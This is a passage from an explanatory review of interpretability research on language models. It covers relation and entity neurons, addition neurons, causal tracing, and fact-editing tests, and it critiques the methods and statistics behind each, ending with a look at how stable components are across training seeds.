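3. Rank the prompts by that output and compute the average precision. This is 1 if every prompt with the relation ranks above every prompt without it, and about 0.2 if the ranking is random.
4. Keep the 3,000 neurons with the highest average precision.

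In the 7B model, the 3,000 were about 0.4% of the pool of 835,584 they came from. This pool is more than twice the number of MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron in a Llama model has two sets of input weights, each set produces a result, and the neuron's activation is the product of the two. Liu and colleagues count the two results separately, and they also count every entry of the MLP block's output vector.

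They then set the outputs of the 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell clearly on the facts used in the search, where zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. It also fell on the held-out facts for most relations. Those facts had new subjects, so the neurons can't all be specific to particular people or companies.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that only the relation can explain the drop, because the two groups of facts share no entities. But the groups must share some answers, since there are far fewer continents than the fifty landmarks. A neuron that promotes the word "Europe", or continents in general, would therefore pass the same test. The prompts also came from the same templates, so a neuron might respond to the word "father" in the question.

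A test in other languages makes that second explanation less likely. Liu and colleagues translated the held-out questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and zeroed the neurons found with English prompts. Accuracy fell in nearly all the languages, so most of the neurons do not depend on English wording. There were exceptions, such as in the 13B model, where zeroing the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated the correct answers in English but not in German.

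### Cumulative effects, sharing and interference

Liu and colleagues report three properties of these neurons. The first is a cumulative effect, in which zeroing more neurons destroys more facts. In the 7B model, zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after they had zeroed 50,000. They suggest that a relation with fewer possible answers depends on fewer neurons. The difference also fits the worry that some of the neurons favour particular answers.

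To check that the effect accumulates, they took the 103 prompts that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons zeroed but incorrectly with 3,000. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed on just 25 of these prompts. It failed on the other 78 only when both groups of neurons were zeroed, so testing either group alone would have missed those failures.

Facts that survived the zeroing tended to be more common than facts that did not. Liu and colleagues measured how common each fact was by counting the documents in Dolma, a public text collection, that mention both its subject and its answer. The difference was statistically significant for the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not for the 7B model (p = 0.11). Dolma is also only a stand-in for Llama-2's training text, which Meta has not released.

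The second property is that relations share neurons. In the 7B model, the sets for father and mother have 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common. Many of the same celebrities appear in both relations, which may explain part of the overlap. The sets for occupation and sport position share 297 neurons, although these relations have almost no subjects in common. Two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11, so 297 is still far above chance. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that overlapping subjects do not account for the entanglement between relations.

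However, the overlap between two relations' neurons is a poor predictor of how zeroing one relation's neurons affects the other. Zeroing the neurons for a person's sport greatly reduced accuracy on sport positions in both models, but zeroing the neurons for sport positions did not have the same effect on sports. Zeroing the constellation neurons reduced accuracy on questions about which continent a landmark is on. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location.

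The third property is interference: zeroing the neurons for one relation improves the answers for another. In the 7B model, accuracy on mothers rose when Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons for any of five other relations. This is the weakest of the three findings. There are only 50 test facts, so each answer changes accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the paper reports that change divided by the original accuracy. If a model first got 20 answers right, one more correct answer would appear as a 5% improvement. With 132 pairs of different relations in each model, some small gains are likely by chance. A gain that appears in both models is more convincing, and there is at least one: zeroing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about company headquarters in both.

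These results also depend on the cutoff. Accuracy on other relations stayed stable, on average, until Liu and colleagues had zeroed between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons, which is partly why they chose 3,000. The sets therefore look fairly specific, but a single cutoff may be too high for constellations and too low for occupations. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* confirms that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, and adds that the results depend on which internal signal the search uses. Liu and colleagues similarly found that zeroing the top 3,000 neurons had little effect on most relations when they restricted the search to one of the two input results, the "up" projection.

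### The same relations in the 7B and 13B models

Some general findings held in both sizes of Llama-2. Most relation neurons were in the middle layers, zeroing more of them made the model fail to recall more facts, and many of them mattered in several languages. The pattern of which relations depend on which others did not carry over from one size to the other.

In the 13B model, several relations about location share many neurons, and zeroing the neurons for a landmark's country strongly affected the other relations, which did not happen in the 7B model. Zeroing the country neurons improved answers about continents in the 7B model but made them worse in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across relations when they compared the two models, although Meta trained both on the same data.

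Zeroing one relation's neurons also affected most other relations less in the 13B model than in the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to represent relations separately. But 3,000 neurons are a smaller share of the larger model (about 0.2%, against 0.4%), which alone could reduce the side effects. The two models also started training from different random weights. With only one model of each size, we can't tell whether size or the random start caused the differences.

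### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues ran the knowledge-neuron search of Dai and colleagues on grammatical agreement because grammar allows a cleaner test than facts do. A question about a capital city has thousands of possible wrong answers, but the choice between "that horses" and "those horses" has only one. The researchers used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in whether they are grammatical.

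In their main experiment, BERT had to fill in "this", "that", "these" or "those" before a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". There were 283 different pairings of one of these words with a noun. Niu and colleagues put each pairing into 1,000 sentences and searched for its neurons. One neuron turned up for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and never for the plural words. Another turned up for 100% of the pairings with "these" or "those", and never for the singular words. (A fuller list in the appendix gives 88% and 81% for the singular neuron.)

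A neuron can recur often without having the function its recurrence suggests. A third neuron appeared for about 90% of the singular pairings but only 3% of those with "these". When Niu and colleagues zeroed it, the effects did not separate singular from plural words, so they left it out.

Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of plural words that had not been used in the search, such as "two", "both", "several" and "various". It made most singular words more likely. Zeroing the singular neuron had roughly the opposite effect, but it was weaker. This is good evidence that the plural neuron does something more general than favour the two words used to find it.

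It also affected words that have no grammatical number. "Scattered" became less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar. But the neuron could also represent the idea of "more than one", which would favour "scattered" because the word usually describes several things. To distinguish these explanations, one could zero the neuron in sentences where "scattered" describes a singular noun and see whether the word's probability still falls.

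The two neurons have a narrower role than handling grammatical number in general. Niu and colleagues found the same two in all four versions of the task in which BERT had to supply the word before the noun, including versions with irregular plurals and with an adjective in between. When BERT had to supply the noun instead, they list 34 singular and 27 plural neurons for the basic version, but neither of the original two. The two are also absent from the lists for verbs and for words like "herself". They seem to help BERT choose a word that fits a given noun, while it relies on other neurons to choose the noun or the verb.

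Even in the original task, the model rarely depended on them. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.8% in the basic version of the task and by 2.0 to 2.7 points in the other three. Probabilities shifted much more, with "this" rising about fourfold and "these" falling by more than half, but the correct word usually started with such a large lead that it stayed ahead.

Niu and colleagues also compared grammar and facts by measuring how similar the pattern of attribution scores across neurons is from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). This similarity was between 0.55 and 0.67 for the eight versions of determiner–noun agreement, and between 0.26 and 0.68 for the eight factual relations they list. In both cases the neurons were mostly in the top layers. The search therefore gives much the same result for grammar as for facts, so finding a few neurons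 near the top of BERT is not a sign that the model stores facts separately there.

### Causal tracing on grammar

Niu and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is". For grammatical agreement, the early site in the middle MLP blocks and the late site near the top blurred together in both individual and averaged traces. Many individual facts also lack a clear separation between the two sites, so the blurring does not distinguish grammar from facts.

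However, one of their published examples is weak evidence. In a sentence about someone criticising "these good documentaries", the plotted probability of "documentaries" ranges only from about 0.00005 to 0.00006. The model was never likely to predict that word, so restoring activations could recover almost no probability. The example with "key" is more informative because the probability of "is" ranges from roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

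### Testing edits by symmetry and synonymy

If a site holds a fact, changing the fact there should change everything that follows from that fact. Researchers usually test an edit on paraphrases of the edited sentence. Niu and colleagues added two stricter tests and applied them to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting facts in a single layer.

The symmetry test reverses the relation. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should continue "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The synonymy test expresses the new fact with a related word. After an edit that changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. The table's third column shows how often the edit worked on the statement it targeted.

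| Model | Edited relation | Edit worked | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonymy | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.37% | Symmetry | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.79% | Symmetry | 25.17% |
| Llama-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonymy | 58.36% |
| Llama-2 7B | Capital of | 100% | Symmetry | 33.40% |
| Llama-2 7B | Capital | 100% | Symmetry | 33.64% |

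The edits nearly always worked on the prompts they targeted, but they carried over to a synonym only a little more than half the time and to the reversed relation at most a third of the time. Edits to grammar were just as narrow. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers", the model also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but it still used "are" after "pilots near the dancers".

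The symmetry test is harsh. The edit did not remove the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, so a model that still answers "Italy" hasn't strictly contradicted the edit. A model might also store the two directions of a relation separately, in which case the edit changed only one of them. The synonymy result is harder to explain away, because the subject and direction stay the same and only the form of the answer changes.

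### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in the words a model produces in particular contexts, which do not amount to knowledge. Several of their results support this: the effect on "scattered", the different neurons for nouns and determiners, and the edits that fail when the answer changes from "linguistics" to "linguist".

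But much depends on what one means by knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge of a fact to persist when the fact is reworded with synonyms or reversed, as philosophers have traditionally required. A researcher who only wants to know which weights make GPT-2 XL output "Ottawa" can accept all their results and still say the fact is stored in those weights. The low rate of overturned choices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that BERT can usually make the same choice without the two neurons but doesn't show what they represent.

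Their evidence also comes from the neurons and layers that two particular methods select. It gives good reason to think that these sites do not act as general records of a fact. Extending the conclusion to MLP blocks as a whole would require showing that no better-chosen set of neurons carries over from one task to another, but in at least one case such a set does.

### Addition neurons that serve four tasks

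Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The researchers had expected that it might instead move around a circle of twelve months, since it represents months in a circular pattern. The model uses largely the same neurons to add weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

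To find the site, they looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream carrying one piece of information, such as the month in the question. They trained the set so that copying the stream's values along those directions from one prompt into another changed the answer as predicted. They did this separately for each task, at the last token of the prompt. In the month, weekday and hour tasks, they could swap either input (the starting point or the number to be added) just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after it, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the result. The block therefore seems to do the adding.

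Next, they checked which neurons in the block write to the directions that carry the result. They kept a neuron if more than 0.4 of the length of its output vector lay along those directions, a threshold they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for plain addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. It also gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the hours neurons were among the 28.

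Feucht and colleagues then zeroed the 28 neurons and, in a separate test, all the other neurons in the block. The table gives the model's accuracy on months, weekdays and hours, for additions of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Model unchanged | Only the 28 kept in the block | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
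| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |

Removing the 28 neurons greatly reduced accuracy on all four tasks, while removing the thousands of others in the block reduced it much less. So within this block, the 28 are close to sufficient when the rest of the network is left in place. They are not strictly necessary for the answer, because accuracy without them stayed well above chance.

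Patching between tasks provides the most direct evidence that they share a computation. Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6+8=" into a question about months. If the computation is shared, the model should then answer February, whatever the question was. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. In the other direction, they copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then gave the predicted number or that number plus 100 (here, 14 or 114) in more than 60% of cases, and it never became more likely to name a month.

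A patch that carried only a general signal, such as "this is an arithmetic question", could not have produced the right number. Quirke looked for this kind of transfer in attention heads and did not find it. The patches also distinguished between sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both become September. Even when the model got a month wrong, a patch often showed that it had computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The patches moved directions in the residual stream, not the neurons' own activations, so the evidence for the neurons' role comes from the zeroing tests and from where the neurons write.

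The 28 neurons respond to different repeating patterns in the sum. Some respond to whether it is odd or even, and others follow cycles of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with a cycle of 10 together indicate a number ending in 2, and those with longer cycles help separate 22 from 12 or 32. Zeroing only the two odd–even neurons moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. Months and weekdays use fewer neurons because they leave out those with the longer cycles, which matter little when the sums are small.

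The neurons also mattered in new wordings, though less consistently. For questions such as "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?", zeroing them cut accuracy from 95% to 50%. For a question about the time of a flight, the unchanged model was only 39% accurate. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered this to 23%, and keeping only those 28 lowered it to 20%, so the rest of the block mattered at least as much for this wording.

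These neurons may carry over better than the relation neurons because adding is the same operation for months and hours, whereas naming someone's father and naming a constellation require different knowledge. The two studies also selected neurons differently. Liu and colleagues chose them by when they are active, while Feucht and colleagues chose them by whether they write to directions already shown to affect the answer. Because the studies used different models and tasks, we cannot tell from them which difference matters more.

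The weekday results are the least clear. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to count as 1, but the patches made sense only if it counted as 5, so they adjusted the numbering after seeing the results. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, and they rely mainly on the zeroing test for weekdays. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so it remains open whether the same 28 neurons help with "four months before July".

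## Single-neuron entity cells tested across wording and seven models

The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B perform one operation on many inputs. A neuron might instead respond to only one entity, such as Barack Obama, whatever the question about him. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for such neurons, which they called entity cells. They found strong evidence for them in one model and much weaker evidence in most of the others.

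The idea comes from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single person or thing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the term began as a joke, and that the human neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Some entity cells in language models also respond to more than one entity.

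### Finding a neuron for each name

Yona and colleagues chose 200 well-known entities: 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. Most came from PopQA, a collection of questions built from the Wikidata database. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons.

For each entity they wrote prompts that named different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Dai and colleagues had instead varied the wording of the same fact. Because the attribute varies here, a neuron that is active on all the Trump prompts is probably not specific to one fact about him.

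Because some neurons are always more active than others, the researchers first normalised the activations. They measured each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and converted each activation a into z = (a − μ) ÷ σ. A z of 5 means that the neuron is five standard deviations above its usual level. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

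S = (mean of z over the prompts)² ÷ (standard deviation of z over the prompts)

The neuron with the highest score became the entity's candidate cell. The score is high when a neuron is far from its usual level, and equally far from it on every prompt. Because the score squares the mean, a neuron that is consistently far below its usual level can also be selected.

The published list has 197 different cells for the 200 entities, so the search rarely picked neurons that respond to names in general. It could have done so because a general prompt can end in a word like "in" rather than a name.

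The number of prompts is a bigger concern, and the paper is inconsistent about it. An appendix describes a full list of 100 attributes "used in our runs". The same appendix gives two questions per entity as the setting for localisation, and the discussion of limitations says two prompts. The difference matters because the score divides by the standard deviation, which two prompts estimate very poorly. Consider two neurons with invented activations:

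| | z on the first prompt | z on the second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | about 60 |
| Neuron B | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.005 | about 200 |

Neuron A responds strongly to the name on both prompts, while neuron B is barely above its usual level. But B scores much higher because its two values happen to be almost equal. Such coincidences are common among half a million neurons. If every neuron's z varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, about 3,000 neurons would have two values within 0.01 of each other. With 100 prompts, B's score would be far lower because it would reflect how much B actually varies.

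A second search suggests that coincidences did not dominate the results. Yona and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, and found the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Further training changes the weights slightly, which would usually be enough to break a match as close as B's. So the search probably found real regularities in Qwen2.5, however many prompts it used, although it may have returned the wrong neuron for some entities.

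### Why the cells are in early layers

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the cells were in layers 0 to 5, compared with about 21% if they were spread evenly over the 28 layers. The two exceptions were the cells for "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27), titles that are also ordinary words.

The cells are at the last token of the subject's name, like Meng and colleagues' early site, but lower in the network. They are in layers 0 to 5, the first fifth of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the MLP effect in GPT-2 XL peaked about a third of the way up. The two results could describe successive steps, in which the model first identifies the entity and then retrieves its properties. Yona and colleagues similarly propose that the cells give access to facts that the model stores across other components.

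They also stress that nothing in the architecture forces the cells into early layers. That is true, but the score may favour those layers. The words before the name differ from prompt to prompt, and the early layers have mixed little of them into the vector at the name, so activations there should vary less, which raises the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect should be strongest in layer 0, and only 16 of the 200 cells are there. Running the same search on ordinary nouns would show how much of the pattern comes from the score.

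### Suppressing a cell

To test whether a cell matters for recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor α, which they lowered from 1 to −3. Setting α to 0 is ordinary zero ablation. A negative α reverses the direction of the neuron's output, so they call the method negative ablation.

Obama's cell is neuron 10,941 in layer 2. At α = −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its recall for Trump hardly changed (from 1.0 to 0.996). The researchers calibrated this scale with names the model had never seen, so a score near 0 means the model does little better on Obama than on an unfamiliar name.

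The paper describes this as evidence that the cell is necessary, but reversing a neuron is a much stronger intervention than removing it. If the neuron normally adds 2v to the residual stream, zeroing it takes away 2v, while setting α to −3 makes it add −6v, a change four times as large. The result shows that this neuron can disrupt recall about Obama without affecting recall about Trump, but not that the model would forget Obama without the neuron.

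Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed automated checks and were labelled trustworthy by Yona and colleagues. The checks required ablation to cause a substantial loss specific to the entity without a general breakdown of the model. They also required the cell to be in an early layer, so the count depends on location as well as the effect of ablation. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82). All 16 cells in layer 0 failed, including those for George W. Bush and Washington, D.C. Either those cells have little specific effect or the checks exclude the first layer.

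For the remaining third of the entities, the search still returned a top-ranked neuron, usually in an early layer. Finding a stable neuron at a name therefore does not show that recall depends on that neuron.

### Activating a cell without the name

The second test asks whether a cell can supply an entity that the prompt does not mention. It works as follows:

1. Replace the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
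2. In the cell's layer, set the activations at X to their average over many entities.
3. Set the cell itself to m + α(v − m), where m is its average value over entities and v is its value when the prompt contains the real name.
4. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most probable next tokens.

One control stopped after step 2, so that X stood for an average entity. The other activated a cell belonging to a different entity.

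Yona and colleagues ran the test on the 131 trustworthy cells, with two questions for each. The model answered only 109 of the 262 questions correctly when given the real name, so they measured the effect of injection on those 109. Activating the correct cell produced a correct answer on 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for each control.

The control with the wrong cell makes this result much more convincing than a comparison with random neurons would. Yavuz's capital-city neurons easily passed a comparison with random neurons, although they seemed to carry no information about any particular capital. Cells for two different entities should both signal "a famous name" well, so the gap between 63.3% and 1.8% must come from something more specific.

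However, the researchers chose the strength α separately for each entity, trying nine values from 1 to 200 and keeping the best. They acknowledge that this could make the result too optimistic, but it can't account for most of the gap. An intervention with a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in nine independent attempts only about 15% of the time.

A large α is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. At α = 1, the cell takes the value it has when the name is present. At α = 200, it is 200 times as far from the average, a value that would never occur in ordinary text. Success at that strength shows that later layers can use the direction of the neuron's output vector to recall the entity, but not that the neuron's normal activity is enough to cause recall. A test with α fixed at 1 would come closer to showing whether it is.

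The scoring is also generous, because it checks only the first token. If the answer is "New York", a model about to write "New Jersey" also passes. The two controls scored low, which suggests that such lucky matches were rare on these questions, but the model may still get the rest of a longer answer wrong.

Activating one neuron worked nearly as well as activating several. Of the 79 entities with at least one question that the model could answer, 41 passed when the researchers activated only the top-ranked neuron, and 42 passed when they could activate more. About one in five of the original 200 entities therefore passed every stage with a single neuron. Some of the others dropped out only because the model could not answer any of the questions about them.

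Yona and colleagues also tried to change a fact, the name of Obama's spouse, by adding a vector at the same layer and token as the cell. They optimised the vector using four prompts about the spouse and penalised changes to six other facts about Obama. We can learn little about the cell from this one example, because the vector could change the residual stream in any direction, not only the one in which the neuron writes.

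### Whether a cell follows the entity or the word

All the prompts used to find a cell contain the same name, so the cell might respond to the name's spelling rather than to the entity. To check this, Yona and colleagues repeated the search with other forms of three names. Different forms of each name led to the same neuron: most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" written in several scripts. The FBI and Paris results are the strongest evidence that the neurons don't just detect a particular string of letters, because the different forms share few or no tokens.

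The published list of cells also contains evidence for the other view. Three pairs of entities share a cell:

| Entities | Shared cell | Passed the ablation checks |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Layer 2, neuron 10,473 | Both |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Layer 1, neuron 7,726 | Both |
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Layer 2, neuron 17,460 | Troy only |

Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token of a name. The simplest explanation is that the neuron responds to "Madrid" and later layers use the preceding words to distinguish the city from the football club. The neuron might still represent the city and not just the word, which would fit the results for Paris, but it would not be a cell for the club.

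Entities whose names end in the same word can have different cells. Mexico's cell is in layer 1 and New Mexico's is in layer 4, so the model has already combined "New" and "Mexico" by layer 4. *Alien* and its sequel *Aliens* also have different cells.

The search found the same neuron for both names in the Troy pair, but suppressing it damaged recall selectively enough to pass only for the city. For Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, both the neuron and the effect carried over, so suppressing this neuron does not erase only one entity. One could test what it represents by activating it at the placeholder X in questions that only make sense for the club, such as which league X plays in.

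It is also unclear whether less famous entities have their own cells. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 MLP neurons, while English Wikipedia has around seven million articles. These layers have too few neurons for each of those subjects to have its own, so combinations of neurons would have to represent most of the subjects the model has learned. Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities, for which a dedicated neuron is most plausible, and they acknowledge that a search for single neurons may miss such combinations.

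### From Qwen2.5 to other models

The cells' effects mostly persisted after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 123 cells passed the ablation checks, compared with 131 in the original model, and activating the correct cell again worked better than either control. But the two models share most of their training, so this is a weak test of whether the finding generalises.

In Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, the cells were also mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities both passed the ablation checks and had a question that the model could answer, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5. The Obama and Trump example gave noisy results, so Yona and colleagues presented London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. Because they chose this pair for its cleaner result, it doesn't show how well entities typically separate in Qwen3.

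Entity cells are in the early layers of both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but an entity's exact layer is not stable between the two models. The paper lists six examples from Qwen3, and none is in the same layer as in Qwen2.5. For instance, Obama's cell is in layer 2 in Qwen2.5 and layer 0 in Qwen3, while Tokyo's is in layer 1 in Qwen2.5 and layer 3 in Qwen3.

The other four models are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; Llama, from Meta; Mistral, from the French company of that name; and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama. The table compares them with Qwen2.5. The last column shows how often the search returned exactly the same neuron for a variant, acronym or translation of a name.

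| Model | Cells that passed the ablation checks, out of 200 | Injection succeeded | Same neuron for other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 of 131 (57%) | Most forms of three names |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 (62%) | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 40% |

Qwen2.5's figure here is 57% rather than 63.3% because the comparison across models uses a different criterion. An entity passes if the probability of the right answer with the cell activated is at least 0.3 times its probability with the real name, and if this ratio exceeds that of each control by at least 0.05. An entity can pass even if the model doesn't know the answer. For example, if the right answer had a probability of 0.1% with the real name and 0.04% with the cell activated, the ratio would be 0.4.

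On this measure, activating a cell works about as often in OLMo as in Qwen2.5. The main difference is that far fewer of OLMo's cells had passed the ablation checks. Their effects also seem less specific, since suppressing the target entity's cell damaged recall about the control entity too. In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the original 200 entities passed both tests.

The search finds the same neuron for other forms of a name more often in Llama (50%) than in any other model, but activating that neuron rarely brings back the facts, with Llama tied for the lowest rate of successful injection. The 50% comes from only ten attempts on each kind of variation, so Llama's lead over the other models may be chance. Still, random selection from hundreds of thousands of neurons would almost never return the same one, so the search is finding something repeatable.

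The cells' location also varies between model families. According to the paper's abstract, the cells cluster mainly in early layers in all seven models. In the four models outside the Qwen family, they are generally deeper and more widely spread, according to an appendix.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may explain why the effects are clearest in Qwen2.5. The Llama model was instruction-tuned, but this is less likely to explain its weak results because instruction tuning made little difference to the cells in Qwen2.5. If the search used only two prompts per entity, it may also have missed the best neurons more often in some models than in others. No independent team appears to have published a replication that could settle this.

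Another possibility is that Llama represents an entity across many neurons, so that no single one has much effect. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) replaced the whole vector at the entity's token with the vector for another entity. In the early layers of four models, including Llama-3-8B, this switched the answer to the other entity's in 90–100% of cases. So in Llama, the vector at that position contains the information that identifies the entity. But this does not show that MLP neurons put it there. In the first layers, the vector is still largely the token's own embedding, so replacing it is close to replacing the word in the prompt.

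## Repeating the analysis with other seeds, sizes and model families

Entity cells were much clearer in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are about the same size, but they come from different companies and differ in their training data, parts of their design and their initial random weights. Any of these differences could explain the result. To find out which changes move a finding to a different neuron or layer, researchers can start with the smallest change, training the same design on the same data from new random weights, and then test other sizes and model families.

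### What counts as the same site in two models

Neuron numbers are arbitrary because swapping two neurons in the same MLP block, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. The same is true of attention heads within a layer. Layers have a fixed order, but the number of layers often differs between models.

Sean Trott's five axes of correspondence, from *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, are five ways in which components of two models might match:

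| Axis | What the two components share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job, wherever they are | Both models have a head that copies a name to the end of the prompt |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | The job falls to heads about halfway up |
| Development | They appear at the same point in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
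| Relations | They interact with other components in the same way | The heads sit one layer above the heads that supply their input |
| Configuration | They have a similar geometry in the weights or activations | The heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum requirement for treating two components as the same, however similar their positions. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence. One example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, where they emerge at similar points in training, depend on heads that attend to the previous token, and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

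To compare positions in models with different numbers of layers, one has to convert between them. If a model has L layers, numbered from 0 to L − 1, the relative depth of layer l is l ÷ (L − 1). Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen2.5-14B has 48. For layer 18 of the smaller model:

- Relative depth: 18 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.67
- Layer at that relative depth in the larger model: 0.67 × 47 ≈ 31

Layer 18 of the larger model has a relative depth of only 18 ÷ 47 ≈ 0.38. Matching layers by relative depth is imprecise because one layer of the smaller model corresponds to about 1.7 layers of the larger.

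There is some evidence that relative depth is the better guide. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers at the same relative depth correspond most closely in a linear mapping between two models with different numbers of layers. The deeper model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. This result concerns whole layers, so an individual head or neuron could still appear at a different relative depth.

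The choice of axis also affects any summary score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a standard measure of how well findings survive a change of seed. If Fᵢ is the set of components found with seed i:

seed stability = the average of Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all pairs of different seeds

Align can be any measure of similarity between two sets. Suppose three copies of a model, trained from different seeds, each have one head that copies names, but it is in layer 9 in the first copy, layer 10 in the second and layer 11 in the third. The seed stability is 1 if Align compares functions and 0 if it compares layer numbers. The definition also allows the seed to be either the model's training seed or the interpretability method's seed. Rerunning a method on one model measures noise in the search, but only retraining the model can show whether the site is specific to one training run.

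### Attention heads in retrained models

Trott tested the position and development axes on heads that attend to the previous token. These heads are simple and useful for predicting the next word, so they are among the components most likely to recur. Trott used four sizes of Pythia (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), a model family that EleutherAI released for research, with nine seeds of each size. Trott ran the models on ten English stories at 16 points in training and measured the average share of attention that each head gives from a token to the one just before it.

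In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads scored higher.

Trott also reports that the models' training curves correlate on average at 0.99 for two seeds of one size and at 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. The time of onset is more informative, but the saved checkpoints around it are at steps 512 and 1,000, so the study can only show agreement to within roughly a factor of two.

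The heads' position was much less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Their position varied even more across model sizes, with only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not intervene on them, so these results are evidence about the stability of their position, not of their effect.

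Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a model instead of one kind. They trained 26 GPT-style designs from scratch, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer design. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each retrained copy, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models.

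Even with matches allowed from any layer, the best match for most heads was at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer. A head's layer is therefore a fairly reliable guide to where its counterpart will be, at least within one model design.

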